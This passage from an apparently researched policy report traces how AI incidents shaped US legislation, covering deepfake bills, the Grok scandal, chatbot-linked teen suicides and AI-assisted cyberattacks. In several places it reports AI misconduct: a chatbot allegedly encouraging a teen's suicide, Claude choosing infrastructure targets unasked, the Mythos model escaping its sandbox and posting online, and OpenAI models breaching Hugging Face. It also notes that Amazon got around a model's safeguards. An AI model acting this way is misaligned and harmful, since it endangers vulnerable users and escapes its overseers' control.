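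| Became law | May 19, 2025 | No |

Both bills came in response to a policy window opened by harm, and the sponsors of both could point to teenage victims, so the problem stream does not explain the difference.

The policy stream does not explain it either, because both bills built on existing laws. Over the previous 12 years, states had adopted many laws against sharing intimate images without consent. By May 2025 the highest courts of six states had upheld such laws against free-speech challenges, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those rulings gave some reassurance about the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal section, which resembles the state laws. The Act's removal rule had less precedent. Critics said that platforms might delete lawful images and that the people who posted them would have no way to appeal. The DEFIANCE Act was arguably the more modest proposal, since it mainly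 extended the 2022 right to sue.

In his announcement, Cruz did give reasons to prefer his remedy, arguing that suing is slow and expensive and can make victims relive the trauma, and that victims often cannot tell who published an image. But these are reasons to have a removal rule as well as a right to sue, and Klobuchar supported both bills.

The technology industry also did not unite against either bill. IBM and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, were among the first supporters of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, even though it placed a new duty on platforms. Dowdall and Conover report in *TAKE IT DOWN Act signed into law* that more than a hundred organisations, including technology companies, eventually endorsed it. One likely reason for the industry's support is that the Act makes compliance easier by protecting platforms from liability if they remove a lawful image in good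 faith.

In June 2024 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected to the DEFIANCE Act on the industry's behalf. She blocked Durbin's request to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can do, and said that the bill could bury platforms in frivolous lawsuits. Durbin replied that it created no liability for them. Lummis said she preferred the bill by Cruz and Klobuchar, which they formally introduced six days later with her as a co-sponsor. The Daily Dot reported that she had financial backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in an AI platform that profited from sexual deepfakes. This does not show that she objected because of the money. Her objection delayed Senate passage by only six weeks.

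By late 2026 the bill's supporters included the AI company OpenAI, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, which tracks what members of Congress say about the bill. The tracker found no current member on record against the bill, but only eight clearly in favour.

The remaining stream is politics. The TAKE IT DOWN Act reached the House in December 2024 but did not pass. Four months later the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Mike Johnson was Speaker both times, and the victims were the same, but the administration had changed. In March 2025 the First Lady, Melania Trump, joined Cruz and the bill's Republican House sponsor at a public discussion with victims. At that event Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, promised to bring the bill to the floor quickly, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House Leaders Pledge to Advance ‘Take It Down’ Act*. President Trump then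 told Congress that he looked forward to signing it, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

The First Lady's support is the most plausible reason for the difference, though one pair of bills cannot prove it. The House also had more time in 2025, when most of a two-year Congress lay ahead, than in December 2024, when it had only a month to act on the bill. But time alone is not enough, since the DEFIANCE Act spent five months in the House in 2024 and has spent almost eleven there since January 2026 without a vote.

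The DEFIANCE Act's main sponsor in the House is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who has herself been a victim of sexual deepfakes. Shortly before she and her colleagues reintroduced the bill in May 2025, its advocates expected it to pass the Senate very quickly and the House a few months later, Axios (2025) reported. In July 2026, four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential campaign. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Stall AOC's Paris Hilton-Backed Bill*, which describes Politico's reporting, notes that the leaders have not confirmed this motive. The four sources were anonymous and wanted the bill to pass, so they had a reason to blame its opponents. According to The Daily Wire, Ocasio-Cortez blamed Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, while House Speaker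 Mike Johnson said that he supported the bill but was unsure where it stood in committee.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act may also have helped close the policy window by making the problem look solved. No House leader has publicly given this reason, but it would explain just as well as the story about Ocasio-Cortez why a bill with so few declared opponents stalled.

### The Grok scandal of January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social media platform, X. In the weeks around New Year 2026, people used it to undress women and underage girls in photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, threatened "fast action", according to The Independent.

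The scandal fits Birkland's definition well. It was sudden and harmful, and politicians learned of it at the same time as the public. It was new for a major platform's own chatbot to mass-produce deepfakes in public, although deepfakes themselves were no longer rare. The victims lived in many countries, so the harm was concentrated in a community of interest rather than a place.

The DEFIANCE Act had been in the Senate Judiciary Committee for almost eight months when Durbin asked the Senate on January 13, 2026, to take it out of committee and pass it. Nobody objected. His speech in the Congressional Record (2026) described the images Grok was producing and complained that X had still not stopped it. He said in a statement to Axios' *Sen. Dick Durbin moves to fast-track AI deepfakes bill* (2026) that such images had "exploded on X with Grok" in the previous few weeks. Bloomberg Government's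 *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) also described the vote as a response to the uproar.

The stalled bill moved within weeks of the Grok scandal, which its sponsor named as a reason. This is good evidence that the scandal determined when the Senate voted, but weaker evidence that it changed the result, because the Senate had passed an earlier version in July 2024, before the scandal. The scandal may have discouraged objections like the one Lummis had made, but she had already let the bill pass once.

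The bill was also a poor match for the scandal. Durbin told the Senate that the bill was critical because X had failed to act, and implied that victims could sue the company. Nine days later Laurel Lee, the bill's leading Republican supporter in the House, said that it was "not a cause of action against a tech company", according to Roll Call's *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* (2026). Durbin had said much the same in 2024 in answer to Lummis. By the sponsors' own account, then, the bill targeted the people who used Grok to make the images, not the company that built it. The European Union has since taken a more direct approach by banning "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs, from December 2, 2026.

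The scandal had very little effect in the House. Johnson said in January that he was "certainly in favor" of the bill, and Ocasio-Cortez described encouraging conversations with him. But the House never sent the Senate's bill to a committee. LegisLetter's *H.R. 3562*, last updated in April 2026, lists no action on the House's own version since the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced it. Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17 and said her team had found sexual deepfakes of 83 of the 156 women in Congress. Johnson's office did not answer when CBS News asked why the bill had stalled, and the House had still not voted by December 2.

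In Congress, the Grok scandal's grade is therefore "agenda effect only". The grade could still rise, since the two-year grading period runs until January 2028, but the bill will lapse if the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. CBS News reports that Jordan will be minority leader in the next Congress, which means the Republicans will no longer control the House. If they really were holding the bill back because of Ocasio-Cortez, that obstacle will largely disappear, but the Senate would have to pass the bill a third time.

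## How did teenagers' deaths after chatbot use lead to new laws?

Several families who believed that a chatbot had contributed to a child's suicide sued the company behind it, and their lawsuits gave state legislators a reason to act. California and New York each passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 and a much stricter one in 2026. Congress heard from the same parents but has not passed a law on the subject.

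A companion chatbot is one that people can use as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, but people can also use general-purpose products such as ChatGPT this way.

### Why the lawsuits mattered more than the dates of the deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent his last months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She later told senators that hers was the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company over a child's suicide, according to Nhando's *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (2026).

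In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death in April of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. According to their complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with more than 90 percent confidence, but never ended a conversation or alerted his parents. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

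The case of Juliana Peralta also shows how much the effect of a death on policy depended on going to court. Juliana, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023, before Sewell Setzer. Her family did not sue Character.AI until September 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis that committee staff wrote for legislators. For almost two years, her death could not influence chatbot policy because hardly anyone outside her family could have connected it with a chatbot.

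A lawsuit can therefore give a private death several of the features that Birkland looks for in a focusing event. The filing makes the harm public on a specific date, and officials learn of it at the same time as everyone else. The complaint names a victim and a company, so the company cannot easily treat the death as part of a general rise in teenage unhappiness. It also describes how the product allegedly caused the harm, which gives legislators something specific to prohibit.

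The complaints also made the chat logs public, so anyone could read what the product had written to a child, much as pictures of oiled birds had let people see the harm from oil spills. Matthew Raine testified in the Senate that ChatGPT told Adam he did not owe his parents his survival and then offered to write a suicide note, according to CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching*. Such messages are hard for a company to defend, even if it disputes what they caused.

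A lawsuit still doesn't fully fit Birkland's definition, because families and their lawyers choose when to file it. The cases also soon stopped being rare, though the repetition probably helped bring about new laws, as it had with the school deepfakes.

Lawsuits are also one-sided evidence. Plaintiffs choose which messages to quote, and a settlement can end a case before a court decides what caused the death. Garcia settled with Character.AI's developer and Google in January 2026. Legislators acted before anyone had established the facts, as Congress did after September 11.

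### The first laws: reminders and crisis referrals

State legislators were already working on chatbots before the Raines sued. Pluribus News reported in 2025 that cases in Florida and Texas had "galvanized" lawmakers. The Florida case was Setzer's, and in the Texas case a family alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged their autistic son to harm himself and turned him against his parents. California, Minnesota, New Hampshire and North Carolina all had chatbot bills that year, and Minnesota's would have banned minors from using companion chatbots.

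New York adopted the country's first safeguards for AI companions with its budget in spring 2025. At the start of a conversation and at least every three hours afterwards, operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, which includes referring the user to a crisis centre, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025).

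Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243, a similar law by the Democratic state senator Steve Padilla, on October 13, 2025. It requires chatbot operators to publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, including referrals to a crisis line. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. People injured by a violation can sue.

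Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that month. AB 1064, by the Democratic assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if they could foresee that it might encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. Newsom said the bill might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors, but he kept the subject on the agenda by promising to work on another bill the following year.

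In its defence in the Raine case, OpenAI said ChatGPT had referred Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times. If so, a law requiring referrals would have changed little for him, which may help explain why the first laws did not satisfy many advocates. His parents' complaint was about what ChatGPT wrote in the rest of the conversation and the lack of any warning to them.

### How California's rules grew

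In early 2026, Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child-safety groups objected to letting a company help write its own rules, and the two sponsors halted the effort. Legislators then based two bills on the measure's framework. One of them, SB 1119, passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

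SB 1119 replaced SB 243's special rules for minors with "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine. Its main provisions, as National Law Review describes them, go well beyond the old rules.

| Subject | SB 243 (2025) | Adam's Law (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Special duties apply if the operator knows the user is a minor | Operators must determine users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children |
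| Self-harm | Protocol with crisis referrals | Protocol with crisis referrals, plus notice to parents of a credible and imminent threat |
| Time | Reminder to take a break every three hours | One hour at a stretch and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings |
| Chatbot's conduct | Measures against sexual content | Measures that also cover simulated romance, excessive flattery and encouraging emotional reliance |
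| Oversight | Annual report to the state from July 2027 | Risk assessment before release and independent audits every two years |

Most of the new duties start on July 1, 2027, and no audit is due before 2029. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over violations of some requirements, including the crisis protocol and the default settings.

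Companies weakened some of these rules but did not stop them. An early draft of SB 243 required outside audits, which legislators removed after the industry objected. SB 1119 brought the audits back, yearly in an earlier version and every two years in the final law. Opponents also complained that a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was too subjective, and the final text instead refers to praise or flattery out of proportion to the context.

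McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have also tried to shape bills in other states to exempt some of their key products. This supports Khanal and colleagues' argument that large technology companies can use a policy window even when they did not open it.

### New York's twelve prohibited features

New York's second law deals mainly with how a chatbot behaves. State senators introduced it in January 2026, five months after the Raines sued. It bans twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

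Several of the bans target false intimacy. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal relationship, offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, use flattery, or ask unprompted questions about the child's emotions. It also may not use sensitive personal information from an earlier session, or information that the child gave more than twelve hours earlier. Other bans cover sexual material, the promotion of suicide or drug abuse, encouragement to keep secrets or avoid seeking help, and putting engagement ahead of safety. The attorney general can ban other features by regulation.

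Operators must check a person's age before offering them these features, and must provide at least one method that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Part of this approach came from AB 1064, the bill that Newsom had vetoed. Two California groups told the Assembly committee that New York's bill built on AB 1064's language, and asked California to adopt parts of the New York bill. The committee's staff suggested aligning the two states' bills, and SB 1119 later gained a provision against simulated romance. In Kingdon's terms, people in the policy stream kept working on the proposal after it failed, and another state's legislature took it up.

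The link between the deaths and the laws is unusually clear. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on October 28, 2026, she read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he was thinking of suicide (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The details match Adam Raine's case. Raine's parents had met several lawmakers to press for protections, according to The Indian Express.

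The laws also match the families' complaints. The Setzer suit described a chatbot that acted as a boy's girlfriend, and New York banned chatbots from claiming relationships with children. The Raines complained that nobody had warned them, and California required companies to notify parents of imminent danger.

Both lawsuits therefore helped lead to state laws. SB 243 was already under consideration when the Raines sued, so Setzer's case better explains why legislators took it up, while the Raine case better explains the laws of 2026. Neither suit is a sufficient explanation, because by then legislators also had a growing list of other cases, and bills on AI and children were common in many states.

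### Congress had the same witnesses but no agreed remedy

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. That month, according to The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from seven companies about how they monitor their chatbots' possible harms. Both cases are so far graded as executive action at the federal level. The two-year period for the Setzer case ended in October 2026, and the one for the Raine case runs until August 2027.

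The GUARD Act was introduced a month after the hearing. Its main sponsors are Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, who have also sponsored legislation on frontier AI. The bill would ban companion chatbots for minors, require age verification, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage children in sexual conversations or encourage them to harm themselves.

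The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026, with bereaved parents in the room, but the bill was further from passage than the vote made it look. The committee had first limited the age checks to companion chatbots and softened the provision on sexual conversations, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Alex Padilla, California's US senator (not Steve Padilla, who wrote the state laws), voted for it but worried about the security of the data that age checks would collect. Ted Cruz also voted for it, although he had just introduced a rival bill.

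Cruz's CHATBOT Act relies on parent-managed accounts instead of a ban. Two of its other sponsors, the Utah Republican John Curtis and the California Democrat Adam Schiff, also introduced the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) on June 23. That bill would set up a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The Senate then had at least three competing bills to address a problem that nobody disputed. This case fits Commons Library's warning that a policy window can close while advocates argue over alternatives.

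The House passed its own package on children's online safety in late June, but differences from the Senate's versions left the prospects for a federal law unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The House version of the GUARD Act was waiting that month for the Judiciary Committee to take it up, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. In August a Senate committee approved four bills of its own, some covering chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

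In early December 2026 neither the GUARD Act nor the SAFE KIDS Act had become law. There is no sign that the full Senate has voted on the GUARD Act since the committee approved it, or that the SAFE KIDS Act has advanced. In November senators still hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass online safety legislation. But Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the measure they had included in a package of amendments was a different one, by Hawley and Dick Durbin, that would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms. The chatbot bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

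CBN News reports that critics blame technology companies' donations to members of Congress. That may be part of the explanation, but the companies also lobbied in California and New York and lost. The more important reasons seem to be that Congress has more places where a bill can stall, and that its members could not agree on whether to ban companion chatbots for minors or let parents control them.

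Party control helps explain the difference among states. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in California and New York. In Michigan, where the parties share control, the Democratic Senate passed a package in late April 2026 that included limits on minors' use of chatbots. The Republican House had not voted on it by mid-October, according to WVPE's *Supporters push for Michigan bills to restrict 'addictive' social media feeds* (2026). A bereaved mother was also campaigning in Michigan, though her daughter's case involved social media. Party control explains less in Congress, since Republicans held both chambers.

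Inaction in Washington left states free to keep passing their own laws. By LaCasse's count, twelve had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a leading proposal for federal preemption, would keep state rules that protect minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). State prosecutors have also used existing laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and that the company had deceived adults, according to the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

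### Are the laws a moral panic?

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that every new technology triggers a reflex to "protect the children". In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), she objects that legislators are copying social media rules that do not work, such as age verification, time limits and bans for minors. In her view, these rules reduce adults' privacy and cut children off from useful tools. She adds that with nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, companies may soon face conflicting requirements in different states.

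Ambrose writes that recent suicides and shootings show a clear need for effective rules. Her argument is about which remedies work, and she recommends better parental controls and measures for conversations about suicide.

Supporters of the laws draw the opposite lesson from social media. Steve Padilla said that California was acting to prevent a repeat of "the social media disaster", meaning that governments had waited too long. The California committee's staff add that SB 1119 mostly covers statements that would probably expose an adult to prosecution or a lawsuit if made to a child. The staff's argument is convincing for sexual conversation and encouragement of self-harm, but much less so for flattery or a two-hour daily limit.

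The criticism that chatbot laws copy social media rules also fits some laws better than others. California's age checks use a signal that parents can set on a child's device, which closely resembles the "child flag" that Ambrose recommends. Her criticism applies more to the GUARD Act, because it would ban companion chatbots for all minors and let companies check ages with government identification. The rules on reminders, flattery and simulated relationships are not simply copies of social media rules, because they deal with things specific to chatbots.

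TechNet, the technology trade association, has a stronger complaint about speed. It told California legislators that SB 243's main duties had only just taken effect and that its reporting duty would not begin until July 2027, so nobody knew whether the law was working. The legislature replaced the law's rules for minors anyway, as one would expect if legislators were responding to new cases while attention was high. The 2026 laws therefore rest on little evidence about how the 2025 laws worked.

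New York's law may also be hard to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, and that the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour is unclear. Business groups call the law unconstitutionally vague, according to *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026).

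Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge in the Setzer case rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the suit continue on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product. The California committee's staff cited that ruling in support of SB 1119. Legislators seeking to regulate chatbots thus had at least one ruling suggesting that they might have more freedom to legislate than Congress had after school shootings.

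## Which AI incidents drew attention but led to no law?

Most AI incidents lead to no law, and many get almost no official attention. Four that came to light between November 2025 and July 2026 closely resembled the breach that alarmed Washington later that July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In three of the four, hackers used AI to carry out most or all of an attack. In the fourth, a model broke out of its test environment. Congress passed no law in response to any of them, although the last involved a model whose abilities led the executive branch to act without Congress.

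### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases where AI caused harm or nearly did. Its editors recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second monitor, which automatically searches the news in many languages. The monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026.

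The number of entries can rise without AI becoming more dangerous. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that the total also depends on how widely people use AI and how readily they report harm. The OECD (2026) found that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all the AI-related events its system had detected was stable. Editors' choices also affect the count. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo because he had searched for older cases there.

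The AI Incident Database still shows how rarely an incident leads to a law. It had reached entry number 1,697 by late September 2026, while the deepfake and chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026 trace back to only a handful of cases. Even a response from the company responsible is unusual. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and found that editors had tagged a response to only 48, or 5 percent. The editors began tagging responses in 2023, but the rate among newer incidents was only slightly higher, at 5.8 percent. Most of these responses were public acknowledgements of the incident by the company, which are much easier to get than a hearing or a bill.

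### Three cyberattacks and an escape

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, examines why the Hugging Face breach alarmed officials when earlier incidents had not. The table draws mainly on this essay. Its descriptions of the coverage are one commentator's impressions, not article counts, and the commentator chose the cases to show that officials had ignored warnings.

| Incident | Harm | Who announced it | Coverage | Response in Washington |
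|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (disclosed November 2025) | Several successful operations by Chinese state hackers | Anthropic | Front-page news | One hearing, shared with other subjects |
| Mexican government records (December 2025 to February 2026) | Theft of hundreds of millions of records | Cybersecurity firms | Very little | None known |
| Mythos sandbox escape (April 2026) | None known | Anthropic, in a 244-page technical document | Very little about the escape | None known to the escape itself |
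| JadePuffer (July 2026) | Ransomware attack on a company's database | Sysdig, a cybersecurity firm | A few specialist outlets | None known |

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several operations. Anthropic's disclosure of the hacking briefly looked like the start of a policy window. But the congressional hearing that followed also dealt with quantum and cloud computing, and by the new year the subject had dropped out of the news. One essay suggests that the response was muted because people were still directing the AI and the public could not see any damage.

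If those were the real reasons, the next two attacks should have drawn more attention. The Mexican theft did far more visible damage. An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine government agencies, including the tax and election authorities, and took records on taxpayers, government employees and victims of domestic violence. In May 2026 Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, reported that Claude had also done most of the technical work in a breach of Mexico's third-largest municipal water utility. The attackers had not planned to go after the equipment that runs the water system, but Claude identified it as a valuable target without being asked. The attempt to reach it failed.

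Sysdig described JadePuffer as the first documented attacker to run a ransomware operation with AI from start to finish. The AI Incident Database included it among 11 entries on AI agents and cybersecurity in its roundup for May to July. According to the essay, even most AI policy specialists missed the report.

At the federal level, GTG-1002 barely qualifies for the grade "agenda effect only", because one shared hearing is hard to distinguish from the usual hearings on cybersecurity. The Mexican theft and JadePuffer have had no known agenda effect. The grades are provisional until at least November 2027. JadePuffer's may never be certain, because the Hugging Face breach became public about two weeks after Sysdig's report, and any later rise in hearings or bills could be due to either incident.

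### How Mythos led to executive action

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks, described how Mythos could escape from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely). The model had reached the open internet and, without being told to, posted on public web pages.

Few people noticed that passage, but the model's skill at hacking got a great deal of attention. It alarmed many national security officials, as well as financial regulators who feared a wave of attacks on banks, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). Connor Leahy of Control AI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, told Kahn and Forlini that the head of the National Security Agency and the director of the CIA had both expressed grave concern.

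Until then the Trump administration had been hostile to AI regulation. It had rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required frontier AI companies to share safety test results with the government. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would favour it over smaller competitors.

In early June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to protect their networks against AI-powered attacks and to set up a classified process for evaluating the hacking abilities of frontier models. The order also invited companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but stated that this did not authorise mandatory licensing.

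Within days the government acted much more forcefully than the order suggested. Anthropic had publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards. After Amazon found a way around those safeguards, the government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic had to switch off both for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls within weeks, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for grading "jailbreaks", or ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. At about the same time, OpenAI said that the government had asked it to delay the full release of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made the model widely available on July 9 after talks about safeguards. The administration denies that these actions amount to a licensing system.

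Mythos therefore gets the grade of executive action, but for its abilities rather than its escape from the sandbox. The June order dealt with hacking, and the export controls followed Amazon's discovery. Kahn and Forlini's account doesn't connect either measure to the escape, the part of the story most like the Hugging Face breach.

Like ChatGPT's release, the Mythos announcement does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, because Anthropic chose the date and nobody had been hurt. It still had influence because the officials it alarmed could act without a new law, as the Federal Communications Commission could after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. A law responding to Mythos would have needed majorities in both chambers to support something close to the licensing that the president's order had just ruled out.

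The advantage of executive action was speed, and Anthropic changed its safeguards within weeks. But a later president can cancel an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's. Executive action may also have made a law look less urgent. Kahn and Forlini cite a Bloomberg report that by mid-July the White House was reviewing a plan for an industry body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, to set standards for frontier AI.

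### Why was the response so weak?

The amount of harm was a poor guide to the official response, as it was in the disease outbreaks that DeLeo and colleagues studied. GTG-1002 made the front pages although the public could see no damage, and Mythos led to executive action without any known harm. The Mexican theft may have led to no law because its victims were mostly foreigners with no representatives in Congress, and each lost only some private data. But where the harm happened and how thinly it was spread do not explain the differences among the four cases.

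The lack of an identifiable victim explains more, at least for Congress. None of these cases had anyone like Elliston Berry or Megan Garcia, who could tell senators what had happened to her or her child. The Mexican records included those of domestic violence victims, but none of them became a public face of the case in the United States. National security officials evidently didn't need a victim to take Mythos seriously. Personal stories may therefore matter mainly for persuading elected politicians, who have to explain their votes to the public.

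Three of the four cases had a hacker to blame, which might also matter. Legislators may see such an attack as a job for the police or the intelligence services, rather than a reason to regulate the AI's developer. But Richards and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in the AI Incident Database. Demand for new laws was greatest after incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of which involved deepfakes, while many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response. They warn that the database is not a representative sample, and demand for a law does not always lead to one. Still, the TAKE IT DOWN Act is consistent with their finding, because its criminal penalties apply to the people who publish the images.

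The difference may be that publishing a sexual deepfake was not a federal crime before 2025, whereas breaking into computers had been one for decades. After a deepfake scandal, legislators could fill an obvious gap by making the act a crime. After a cyberattack, the culprit had already broken the law, so anyone who wanted a new law had to argue for rules on developers, which are much more controversial. Having a criminal to blame therefore probably makes rules for developers harder to pass, though it does not stop legislation in general.

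How companies disclosed the incidents helps explain why so few people heard of them. Anthropic described the Mythos escape deep in a long technical document, and Sysdig's report reached mainly cybersecurity specialists. Anthropic gave GTG-1002 a dedicated announcement, and that case got by far the most coverage of the four.

An escape like the one by Mythos, with no injury, could easily fall outside the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and the European Union, and officials would then learn of it only if the company chose to tell them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how these laws define the incidents that companies must report. Under SB 53, California's law for frontier AI developers, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get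 around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act defines incidents by harm that has already happened, so it leaves out near misses.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* favours the related explanation that an incident gets noticed when someone with authority says it matters. This fits GTG-1002, which Anthropic publicised, and the Mexican theft, for which Anthropic issued no comparable alert and left the details to lesser-known firms. It also fits the response to Mythos, if intelligence chiefs' warnings influenced the White House. Abraham and colleagues give an example from outside cybersecurity, in which a post on the AI Incident Database's blog declared that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model" and the *Guardian* reported the finding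 as a study four days later. The confident statement seems to have attracted more attention than any individual fraud in the database.

But people with authority are more likely to speak up about incidents that are already serious, so their warnings may partly result from an incident's importance. The essay concedes that OpenAI's model showed a more serious hacking ability in July than Anthropic's models had in similar incidents. Kahn and Forlini also note that many people dismiss AI companies' warnings as marketing, since a company that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful. And GTG-1002 had a prominent announcer and heavy coverage, but Congress still lost interest within weeks. Publicity can explain which incidents people hear about, but the lack of a law has more to do with the missing victims and the disagreement over regulating developers.

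### Does repetition build pressure or wear it out?

O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, argues that rarity, one of Birkland's conditions, matters less than the accumulation of events. The school deepfakes and the chatbot lawsuits fit this view. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made a similar point to Kahn and Forlini after the Hugging Face breach, saying that it might not lead to regulation by itself, but that American regulators had now had several "wake-up moments", including Mythos.

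Repeated events do not automatically lead to policy change, however. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* compares 85 countries over eight years and finds that neither the number nor the severity of disasters was generally associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk. The result holds after allowing for national income, the policies each country started with, and the type of hazard. These findings are national averages, so repeated events might still matter in places where someone has a proposal ready.

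The opposite prediction is that people become numb to such events. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* uses Google searches to measure public interest in 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. The paper suggests that information overload, misinformation and political polarisation have made such events less able to hold attention.

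This is weaker evidence about the effect of repetition than the word "numbing" suggests. The paper compares periods, so it shows that people searched less for hurricanes after 2020, but not that earlier hurricanes were the reason. It implies that any AI incident today will struggle to get attention, not that a fourth incident will get less than the first. Google searches also measure public curiosity, and legislators may behave differently.

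GTG-1002 made the front pages, while the Mexican theft and JadePuffer were barely noticed. This drop in attention could be a sign of numbing, but it could equally be because Anthropic announced GTG-1002 and less prominent firms reported the other two. The Hugging Face breach came after all four incidents and drew a stronger reaction from elected officials than any of them had. That is hard to reconcile with numbing and fits accumulation better, though the breach may simply have been more alarming. Checking whether officials mention the earlier incidents when they explain why they are acting could help distinguish these two explanations.

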